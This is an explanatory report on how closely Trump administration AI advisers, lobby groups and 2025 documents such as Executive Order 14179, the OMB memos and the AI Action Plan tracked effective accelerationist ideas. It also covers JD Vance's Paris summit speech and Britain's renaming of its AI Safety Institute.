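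### Sriram Krishnan

Sriram Krishnan was the most direct link between Andreessen's firm and the White House staff. He was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz from 2021 to the end of 2024 and was there when Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. On December 22, 2024, Trump named him senior White House policy adviser on AI, a job he held from the inauguration until June 30, 2026. Some of Trump's supporters, including the activist Laura Loomer, objected loudly, mostly over immigration and Krishnan's Indian birth.

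Like Sacks, Krishnan could advise but not regulate. He worked on the AI Action Plan, went with Vice President JD Vance to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and joined talks in the Middle East that May about spreading American AI there. Trump gave Krishnan the main credit for the December 2025 order on state laws, which most press coverage associated with Sacks. It's unclear which of them did more of the work on the order.

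In public, Krishnan defended the policy in terms of China and market share. In 2025 he called AI development "an existential race with China" and said the country whose products had the larger market share would win. As he left office, he promised that under Trump there would be no "FDA for AI", meaning no agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Bayeslord had made a similar comparison in 2023, but it was common among opponents of licensing, and Krishnan could have heard it elsewhere.

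### Michael Kratsios and Dean Ball

Michael Kratsios worked for the investor Peter Thiel before joining the White House in Trump's first term, when he became the government's chief technology officer. Under Biden he was an executive at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI models. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed him as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Of the AI advisers described here, only Kratsios held a post that Congress had created and that required Senate approval, though the office coordinates research and advises the president rather than regulating companies.

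Kratsios is useful evidence about e/acc because his views predate the movement. He was already a senior technology adviser in 2019, when Trump signed the first executive order on AI, which stressed American leadership for the sake of the economy and national security. The following year, the White House told agencies to avoid rules that needlessly held back AI. In his second period in government, Kratsios kept to similar themes and added the export of American technology. At an Asia-Pacific ministerial meeting in 2025, he presented the United States as the "global partner of choice", according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. In January 2026, he was the only witness listed for the House Science Committee's hearing *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*.

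Dean Ball worked for Kratsios's office from April to August 2025 and drafted much of the AI Action Plan. He was a policy writer, not an investor, and came from the Mercatus Center, whose analysts had criticised Biden's order. Ball opposed California's main AI safety bill and favoured light regulation. But in October 2024 he co-wrote a TIME article with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The article called for the leading AI companies to be more open about their models and the risks, which suggests that Ball did not see all safety advocates as enemies. He left Kratsios's office for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

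### JD Vance's years in venture capital

Vance worked for an investment firm that Thiel had co-founded. In 2019 Vance co-founded Narya Capital, an Ohio firm whose backers included Thiel and Andreessen. Thiel later funded much of the outside spending that supported Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. By the time Trump appointed Sacks as czar, Vance was close to him.

Vance therefore had business ties to these investors several years before e/acc had a name, but those ties don't seem to have made him a reliable accelerationist. In March 2025 he spoke at a summit in Washington hosted by Andreessen Horowitz (pictured in *Tech Giants Push Policy Power*) and described himself as a member of two "tribes", the techno-optimists and the populists. Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher writing in UnHerd, saw Vance as trying to balance the two. Vance had promised deregulation to the industry and a seat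 at the table to workers whom AI might replace. A vice president has few formal powers over policy, so Vance was mainly useful to the investors as a sympathetic listener near the president.

### The science council and the "All-In" podcast

When Sacks left the czar's job, he became co-chair of the science council with Kratsios, as Mitchell reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). The council is a federal advisory committee and can only make recommendations, although Sacks told Bloomberg that these could now cover technology beyond AI. In Trump's first term, the council was inactive for nearly three years. After the 2024 election, Trump chose its leader within weeks but did not announce its members until March 25, 2026, the day before Sacks said he was leaving.

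The members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Friedberg. Coin Insider's *David Sacks Leaves White House Crypto Czar Role for PCAST Co-Chair Position* describes another member, Coinbase co-founder Fred Ehrsam, as a link to the crypto industry. Andreessen, who called e/acc's founders patron saints in 2023, now has an official role, though it gives him little that he couldn't already get by calling Sacks.

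Friedberg and Sacks are two of the four hosts of "All-In", a podcast on technology, business and politics. Sacks kept co-hosting it while he worked at the White House. In July 2025, "All-In" and the Hill & Valley coalition hosted the Washington event where Trump presented the AI Action Plan. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) described celebrations in the form of a live podcast. Sacks's lawyers later said that the podcast's sponsorship was non-commercial.

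Basu argues that the circle around the show supplies the White House with both ideas and people. Brad Gerstner, an investor and frequent guest host, helped devise Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children. In September 2026 another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, was among the rumoured candidates for a new post in charge of AI. The Washington Examiner reported in October that Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new AI task force. The hosts do not agree about everything, and Jason Calacanis, the moderator, often criticises Trump on Iran and inflation. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead.

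The limits of this kind of influence became clearer once the advisers began to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) describes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as the main figures in AI policy. Lutnick had just used export controls against Anthropic, a power that neither Sacks nor Krishnan ever had. Their closest ally still on the staff was Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with them to override state AI laws. Sacks could still reach Trump and had helped persuade him that spring to weaken a plan for reviewing new models, but the officials he was now arguing with could act without him.

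### How close the advisers were to e/acc

Claims that e/acc influenced Washington may mean that officials used the label, endorsed the movement's texts, or only wanted similar policies. There is good evidence that they wanted similar policies. In *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) described Sacks as the leader of Washington's accelerationists and said that he, Krishnan and Kratsios were pushing for rapid deployment and minimal regulation. She found the same outlook in Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, but she did not show that any of the three had taken it from there. Many more people want to build AI quickly, before China does, than support e/acc.

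| Person | Official role | Closest documented tie to e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Science council member from March 2026 | Endorsed its founders and their writing |
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar, January 2025 to March 2026; then co-chair of the science council | Shared policy aims |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior AI adviser, January 2025 to June 2026 | Shared policy aims; former partner at Andreessen's firm |
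| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office from March 2025 | Shared policy aims, some of them since 2019 |
| Dean Ball | Adviser in the same office, April to August 2025 | Shared some policy aims |
| JD Vance | Vice president from January 2025 | Shared some policy aims; Andreessen backed his fund |
| David Friedberg | Science council member from March 2026 | Unclear; co-hosts a podcast friendly to accelerationists |

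Only Andreessen clearly belongs to the movement, and he was the last to join the government's advisory structure, after the administration had issued its main AI orders. The classifications of Sacks, Krishnan and Friedberg are less certain, because each has talked for hundreds of hours on podcasts and posted constantly online, and one of them may well have praised e/acc by name there. Such praise would change how that person is classified, but it wouldn't prove that the movement had changed their mind.

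Jim O'Neill, whom The New Atlantis had listed among those interested in e/acc, became deputy health secretary in June 2025. AI policy was at most a small part of his work in that job.

### The Alliance for the Future

E/acc gained a lobbying group of its own in early 2024, when Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who wrote a newsletter about AI, launched the Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit with Verdon on its board. In its founding manifesto, the group quoted Andreessen and Thiel, attacked "escalating panic" about AI and opposed any licensing scheme. Its tax status, 501(c)(4), allows it to lobby and to keep its donors secret. The manifesto ended with an appeal for donations, but it is unclear how much the group raised.

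The Alliance for the Future's first prominent campaign was against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Transformer article *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau* identified several false claims in the campaign, including that the bill would create a body with "police powers" that could jail people for AI research. It also documented a history of racist and sexist remarks by Chau. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, but Google, Meta and OpenAI had also opposed it, so the Alliance can't claim much of the credit.

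Chau later left Alliance for the Future, whose *About Us* page lists him as a former executive director and names no successor. The page lists the computer scientist Perry Metzger as chairman, Verdon and Jon Askonas as the other board members, and two fellows. Askonas is also a senior fellow at the think tank that Ball joined. This overlap shows how closely connected these circles are, but little about who influenced whom.

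The Alliance became a fairly ordinary lobby group. From February 2025 it was a client of Hilltop Advocacy, a consulting firm registered to lobby. That March it answered a White House request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) asked the government to support open models, punish misuse of AI without restricting the technology itself, stay out of AI treaties and override state AI laws. Where the government could not override those laws, the Alliance suggested using federal grants to discourage states from regulating.

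Some of the Alliance's proposals resemble the plan Trump released in July, which encouraged open models and told agencies to take states' AI rules into account when giving out money. But nothing suggests that officials needed the Alliance to give them these ideas. The White House received more than 10,000 responses, and much richer organisations, including OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, also asked for federal law to override the states.

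The submission shows that by the time e/acc's ideas reached Washington in an official document, their own supporters had rewritten them in the language Republicans were already using. Verdon's *Notes* had hardly mentioned China. The Alliance compared the number of Chinese and American engineers, warned that Chinese open models would spread Chinese narratives, discussed drone warfare in Ukraine, and cited Commodore Perry's arrival in Japan in 1853 as a lesson for countries that turn away from technology. Verdon's praise for the states' Covid-19 experiments had seemed to favour letting states set their own rules, but the Alliance described 50 different sets of AI rules as a "compliance nightmare", much as Andreessen called them "a startup killer".

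The Alliance for the Future's later statements also supported positions that Trump's officials or Republican leaders had already taken. In May 2025 it wrote to Senate leaders in support of a House-passed pause on state AI laws (Alliance for the Future, 2025). In October it sent the White House science office a list of six priorities, including faster permits for data centres. *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* explains why it signed a letter on overriding state laws organised by a larger group, Americans for Prosperity. In 2026, *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* praised Trump's proposals for a national AI law.

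The two submissions to the science office, in March and October 2025, are the nearest thing to documented contact between Verdon and the administration. Both came from an organisation on whose board he sat. There is no known public record of him meeting Trump's officials, though private meetings often leave no record.

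## The 2025 executive orders and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other orders and actions. The document he signed, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy and gives no separate reason for revoking the AI order.

### What the revocation ended

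By the time Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, agencies had done most of what it asked. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that Biden's officials had reported meeting their goals, apart from a few deadlines in 2025. Revoking the order did not withdraw the reports and guidelines that agencies had already published. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the order's work was "completed, whether or not it's rescinded".

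The revocation had more effect on companies' reporting duties, which had been the investors' main complaint, but the reporting system barely existed by then. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on foreign customers who train large models through American cloud providers. It also ran a pilot survey of AI developers that year, and in September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports on very large models and computing clusters. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, the department finished neither rule before Biden left office, and Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped both.

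Some of Biden's programme survived because it did not depend on the order. The AI Safety Institute, Commerce's testing body, relied on the department's older powers. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computing power, had lost its founding document but could keep running. Two Office of Management and Budget memos on how agencies use and buy AI stayed in force until replaced. Trump also initially kept two orders that Biden had signed that January, on AI data centres and cybersecurity.

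The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that the repeal itself "had little substantive impact" and that rewriting the two memos could matter more. That seems right for existing rules, but AI companies could now plan on no new reporting rule.

### Executive Order 14179

On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is less than two pages long and places no duties on companies. Trump told his science adviser, the AI czar and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed. Until they could do so, they had to grant any available exemptions. The same three officials had 180 days to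 write an action plan, and the budget office had 60 days to revise its memos.

The new policy was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". All of the order's language can be explained without e/acc. Most of the wording of the policy statement comes from the 2024 Republican platform and Trump's 2019 order on AI. "Dominance" is stronger than "leadership", but Trump had used it about energy since his first term. The new order also calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which develops the platform's complaint about left-wing ideas.

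### The budget office's memos

The Office of Management and Budget issued its new memos on April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline. M-25-21 covers how federal agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither memo regulates what companies may build or what they may sell to other customers.

Under M-25-21, agencies had to publish strategies for removing obstacles to their own use of AI. They kept the chief AI officers Biden had required, who were now expected to promote AI as well as manage it. The memo also merged two of Biden's categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into "high-impact" AI, and kept risk rules for it. Under M-25-22, agencies were to prefer American AI products, avoid dependence on a single supplier and limit what suppliers do with government data. Biden's purchasing memo had included similar guidance on suppliers and data.

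One visible result was a shorter form for the inventories that agencies publish of the AI systems they use. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) found that the number of questions about each system fell from 62 in 2024 to 36 in 2025. (In 2023 there had been ten.) Agencies no longer had to explain how they notify people who are dealing with an AI-enabled service, or report whether a system can act without direct human involvement. But the budget office also dropped a question about how long staff had waited for software tools, which was a way to find out where bureaucracy was slowing AI down.

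### The public comments

While the budget office worked on the memos, the White House science office asked the public what the action plan should contain. Comments closed on March 15, and in April the office published 10,068 of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort them. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), about 93 per cent came from individuals, and about 95 per cent of those concerned copyright. Most were very short and hostile to AI. IFP found 721 submissions from organisations, which were more likely to contain detailed proposals, and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, 605 concerned evidence of AI's risks, and only 156 concerned open-source AI. The companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, tended to avoid discussing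 risk.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the comments by outlook, and they read 45 submissions closely. They found that venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly. Andreessen Horowitz objected to "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear" and wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate how developers build it. The paper also classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationist, while Microsoft and IBM put more weight on public trust and voluntary standards.

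These labels can't show how far e/acc had spread. The researchers told the language model to identify accelerationists by phrases such as "cut red tape", "maintain global dominance" and "compete with China", all of which a company could use without having heard of Verdon. The researchers also had a separate category for national security hawks, defined partly by talk of a global technology race, so the two groups overlap.

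*AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, provides the best evidence about whose proposals succeeded. It compares 755 organisations' comments with the finished plan. The table combines its findings with submissions that Carvão and colleagues quoted.

| Proposal | Some of those who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Partly adopted, through conditions on federal money |
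| Encourage open models | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare | Adopted |
| Expand energy supply and data centres | Many organisations | Adopted, with looser environmental rules |
| Create a centre for sharing information about AI security threats | True Ventures | Adopted, under the Department of Homeland Security |
| Limit AI companies' legal liability | True Ventures | Left out |
| Keep the government's AI testing body, and require tests if serious security risks appear | Anthropic | Body kept; no required tests |
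| Pass a national privacy law | Many organisations | Left out |
| Set rules for high-risk uses of AI | Many organisations | Left out |
| Protect creative work from use in training AI | Nearly all the individuals | Left out |

A match between a comment and the plan does not prove that the comment had any effect. Everyone from chip companies to universities wanted more infrastructure, and Trump's officials already wanted it too. The plan's omissions are more informative. It leaves out the public's most common complaint, which was about copyright, though Trump argued against strict copyright enforcement in his speech launching the plan. The venture capitalists did not get everything they wanted either. True Ventures had asked for a liability shield, and Andreessen Horowitz for federal rules to replace the states', which only Congress could provide.

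Some of the plan's priorities came mainly from inside the administration. The association found that few organisations had asked for action against "woke AI", which became a major theme of the plan and the subject of a separate order. The plan also went further than most comments did on export controls, chip manufacturing and military use of AI.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, under the main title "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed it as authors. Dean Ball, who drafted much of it, wrote in a post also titled *America's AI Action Plan* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he and his colleagues had looked for steps agencies could take within one to three years using existing money and legal powers. Ball also gave other agencies much of the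 credit for improving the text, which makes it harder to attribute any passage to one adviser or investor.

The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions under three headings, which the White House calls pillars:

- **Accelerating innovation.** Agencies should look for regulations to repeal, encourage open models, use more AI themselves and fund research. They should also consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money.
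- **Building infrastructure.** The government should speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, strengthen the electricity grid and train more electricians and other skilled workers.
- **International diplomacy and security.** The United States should sell complete packages of American AI to its allies, tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and test frontier models for national security risks.

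The AI Action Plan's recommendations do not have the force of law. The AGORA database, which reproduces the plan as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), classifies it as applying mainly to the government, as it did Biden's order. Most of the recommendations name a lead agency but set no deadline, whereas Biden gave agencies deadlines. Agencies could therefore act quickly on the parts they liked and leave the rest.

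Some agencies did act on the plan. In September 2025 the science office asked businesses and the public which federal regulations were holding AI back, as the plan had recommended. In December the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service. The commission had accused Rytr of making fake product reviews easy to produce, and it cited the Action Plan as a reason for the reversal. Other recommendations needed new laws or funding to last, and in January 2026 the House Science Committee was still treating the plan as material for future legislation.

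### The data-centre permitting order

Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, and unlike the plan, they bind federal agencies. One deals with "woke AI", another with exports of American AI, and the third, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, with construction. A data-centre project can qualify for help under the third order if, for example, its backers commit at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand to the grid, roughly what 80,000 American homes use.

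Large projects that need federal permits or money often require an environmental review, which can take years. Trump told agencies to find kinds of work they could exempt from full review and to use an existing fast-track process for big projects. If federal funding covered less than half of a project's cost, agencies were to presume that the funding alone did not make a review necessary. The interior, energy and defence departments had to offer suitable federal land. The Commerce Department had to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

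The order also revoked Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. Biden had wanted data centres on federal land too, but with measures to limit their environmental impact. Both presidents had decided that the government should help AI companies build, so much of the change was in the conditions attached to that help.

A data centre on private land may need little from the federal government beyond a few environmental permits, but it also needs a grid connection and usually the consent of a local council. An executive order cannot supply either. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, using powers that Trump's order did not change.

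### The argument over deregulation

The administration argued that American companies would stay ahead if the government got out of their way. Sacks said, "We've got to let the private sector cook", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. In his first major speech in office, Kratsios blamed regulation for the country's failure to achieve "limitless energy". The plan itself makes the more cautious argument that AI is at too early a stage for heavy rules. Officials who regulate a technology before they understand it may well ban useful things and miss dangerous ones.

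The case is strongest for energy and construction, where companies could point to particular permits that delayed them. It is weaker for AI models, because there were few federal rules to remove. The AI Action Plan says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which implies that the order had not yet created one. The plan's first recommendation was to ask businesses what the barriers to AI were, six months after Trump had promised to remove them.

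The AI Action Plan also says that established organisations, such as hospitals, are too slow to adopt AI, partly because of "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Its proposed remedies include testing sites and national standards for particular industries. Repealing other rules would not make a hospital buy an AI system sooner if it is waiting for a standard.

Critics objected mostly to what the plan left out. A statement in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* called the plan "highly unbalanced" because it promoted AI and mostly ignored the harm AI could do to people. Color Of Change, a civil rights group, said the plan made it more urgent to protect Black communities from exploitation by technology companies. KD Chavez of the Climate Justice Alliance accused the government of opening the floodgates to the technology and oil industries.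 The first complaint is somewhat overstated, since the plan supports research into making AI systems more reliable. But the plan gives people no new right to challenge the decision when an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan or a job.

The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise for the plan from much of American business. Chevron's chief executive called it "bold and necessary", and American Beverage, a trade group for soft drink companies, also praised it. Oil and soft drink companies had their own reasons to like cheap energy and fewer rules.

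### How the documents compare with e/acc

Opposition to licensing is the e/acc position that fits the 2025 documents best. Neither Executive Order 14179 nor the Action Plan proposes a licence for training or releasing a model. The plan's introduction, annotated in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), also quotes Vance's remark that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Verdon had made the same argument about regulatory capture, but Horowitz and many economists before him had too, so the quotation does not show where Vance got it.

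The AI Action Plan supports open models, as e/acc does, but for different reasons. Bayeslord was concerned about concentrated power. The plan says that open models help startups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It calls for those models to be "founded on American values". Support for openness was less of a break with Biden than it looked. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that Biden's Commerce Department had recognised many benefits of open models in 2024.

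The AI Action Plan contradicts e/acc's founding ideas most clearly on chips. Verdon and bayeslord had feared that control over chips could be used to control AI. The plan proposed exploring location tracking for advanced chips, to keep them out of hostile countries, and new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines. These measures are aimed at foreign rivals, not American startups. But tracking chips abroad would give the government some of the tools it would need to track them at home, and e/acc's founders had objected to the tools as well as to the people who might control them.

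The plan also gives the government a large role in AI's development. The Pentagon would arrange priority access to private computing power for national emergencies, and intelligence agencies would collect information on foreign AI projects. The plan lists the Defense Production Act among the powers to use for investment in manufacturing, though not the part of the act on which Biden had based his reporting rules. It reflects a trust in markets that Verdon shared, but it also calls for the state to supply land, money and customers.

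The AI Action Plan's position on state laws was meant to please two groups. The plan proposed keeping federal AI money from states with "burdensome" rules, but promised not to interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws". Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, thought the threat would depend on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related" funding. Only the promise fits Verdon's case for competing experiments.

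The main purpose of both documents is national dominance, which was not part of the founders' programme. The plan opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That aim conflicts with Verdon's opposition to control by any one government. It is closer to the passage in Andreessen's manifesto about American strength, though presidents had talked that way about technology since the space race, which the plan mentions. Chilukuri also saw a practical problem, because allies who already worry about depending on American technology may not want to buy it from a country that says it intends to dominate them.

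The AI Action Plan leaves out e/acc's more distinctive ideas, such as its appeal to thermodynamics and its claim that delaying AI is a form of killing. It does promise "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", in language much like Andreessen's. Its assurance that AI will complement workers' jobs and not replace them is meant for the populist right, Republicans who distrust large technology companies. The plan also calls for "constant vigilance" against misuse, theft and "emerging and unforeseen risks", although Andreessen had put "existential risk" on his list of enemies.

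## JD Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit

The remark about incumbents quoted in the AI Action Plan comes from a speech Vance gave in Paris on February 11, 2025, three weeks after taking office. He spoke to foreign leaders and technology executives at the third in a series of international AI summits. The first summit was about AI safety, which Vance said he had not come to discuss.

### The summits before Paris

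Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to NPR (Shivaram, 2025), it was meant to get world leaders to talk about safety after the rise of tools like ChatGPT. The United States and China both signed a declaration there warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

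Of the summits listed in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), only the Bletchley meeting had "safety" in its title. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, chose innovation, investment, the environment and wide access to AI as the main themes, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The organisers hoped to attract money to European AI companies. Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a reply to Trump's "drill, baby, drill" (AP, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025).

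Diplomats had also finished most of their work on the summit's joint statement before Vance spoke. The European Union's member states approved it on February 6, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Most of it concerns the public interest, sustainable development and unequal access to technology between countries. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, "safe" is one adjective in a list that includes "human-centric" and "ethical", so the hosts had already played down safety before Vance dismissed it in his speech.

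### What Vance said

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that conferences like this one were often too "risk averse", and that the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he allowed that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window". He compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he had held the day before, saying it was dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones.

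An effective accelerationist could agree with all of that, but so could many Republicans who had never heard of the movement. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his vision as one of "permissionless innovation", or letting people try new things without first asking for approval. Adam Thierer, who works at the institute, published a book called *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014. Vance also gave a national reason for hurrying, warning that holding back would endanger the project that Lafayette and America's founders had begun, whereas Andreessen had written about the lives that faster AI would save.

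Vance's complaints about Europe were mostly about trade. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His examples were the Digital Services Act, which tells online platforms how to deal with illegal and harmful content, and the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that he said had imposed heavy legal costs on small firms and led some to block European users. Neither law is mainly about AI, and Vance did not mention the AI Act, which the European Union had passed the year before. E/acc's founders disliked heavy regulation anywhere, but American vice presidents ordinarily defend exporters from foreign rules.

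Vance's promise to keep American AI free of "ideological bias" repeated the 2024 Republican platform. He mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and said a government should not keep adults from reading opinions it considers misinformation. Andreessen had likewise listed "trust and safety" among his enemies, but conservatives had been accusing technology companies of bias for years before e/acc existed.

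Vance came closest to e/acc when he talked about big companies. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. Verdon had argued the same in 2023. Vance also promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers". Andreessen and Horowitz had named their political agenda "Little Tech" the previous summer. The phrase is the best evidence in the speech that Vance borrowed from the investors, though it comes from their firm's lobbying and not from Verdon's *Notes*. Vance also raised a worry more typical of the populist right, that huge companies would use AI to censor people or control their thoughts.

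Vance's remarks on workers did not draw on e/acc. He said AI would never replace human beings, and promised American workers "a seat at the table" in every major federal decision. He tied this to immigration and trade, arguing that a workforce trained to use AI would bring back jobs that companies had moved abroad. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, noted in *Emergency blog post* that Vance had sided with economic populists against the "tech right". Brundage, who had helped build a team at OpenAI to study AI's effects on work, warned that nobody had a plan for making sure AI would assist workers and not replace them.

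Vance's last target was China, which he never named. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. He warned countries tempted by cheap, subsidised technology that they would be "chaining" themselves to "an authoritarian master". His examples were security cameras and 5G equipment. In Trump's first term, American officials had spent years urging allies not to buy 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Vance also wanted the most powerful AI systems to run on chips designed and made in America. These positions on trade and national security fit Andreessen's passage on American strength, but they require the government to decide who may have advanced chips, a power that Verdon and bayeslord had feared.

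### Reactions to the speech

The best-documented praise came from business groups and conservative think tanks, not from Verdon or bayeslord. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits about safety. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, read the speech as a warning to the European Union, Silicon Valley and the Chinese Communist Party. Silicon Valley's place on that list fits poorly with the claim that Vance was acting on its behalf. The speech apparently did not harm his relations with Andreessen's firm, since he opened its conference five weeks later.

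Brundage, who takes the risks of AI seriously, was less alarmed by the speech than its "hand-wringing" line might suggest. He was glad that Vance wanted to protect AI technology, which he took to include model weights, from theft, and he thought security might win the bipartisan support that safety had not. He thought Vance was open, at most, to light rules aimed at extreme risks. He found the remark about safety not going out the window stronger, in some respects, than a leaked draft of the summit statement.

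Brundage also answered the argument about incumbents. He agreed that governments should beware of rules written by the industry, but pointed out that people outside the big companies were giving the same warnings. Company leaders also kept talking about catastrophe under Trump, when they had little to gain from it. This is a good reply to the claim that AI companies warn of danger only to get regulations that suit them, but it doesn't show that any particular rule they propose is good, which was Vance's narrower question.

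European leaders conceded some of Vance's argument. Macron, speaking after Vance had left, said he too wanted to cut red tape but that people would not trust AI without regulation, according to DW. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that AI had to be safe and that Europe had to make its rules easier, AP reported. She attacked American steel tariffs earlier that day, then met Vance in the afternoon. In front of reporters, she praised the optimism in his speech and did not mention their disagreements (Sanger, 2025, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*).

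### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The European Union, the African Union and sixty national governments, including China's, signed the summit statement. The United States and Britain refused, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette.

The Americans gave no official reason for not signing the summit statement. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that they had objected to its wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". This is plausible because Trump had spent his first weeks in office cancelling diversity programmes and climate commitments. If the reports are right, the United States rejected the statement over words Republicans disliked in any context, and the dispute had little to do with how fast to build AI.

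British officials said they agreed with much of the text but found it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, so it can't have shared the reported American objection to sustainability. The prime minister's spokesman said they were not aware of the American reasons. Sceptics suspected that Britain wanted to please Trump, and the public record doesn't rule that out. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain had weakened its own standing on AI by refusing to sign.

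### Britain's AI Security Institute

On February 14, three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Britain had set up the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Kyle made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, where Vance also spoke that day.

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on serious dangers, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on criminal uses such as making images of child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Vance would have had little reason to object to that sentence, and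 Kyle may have written it with Washington in mind.

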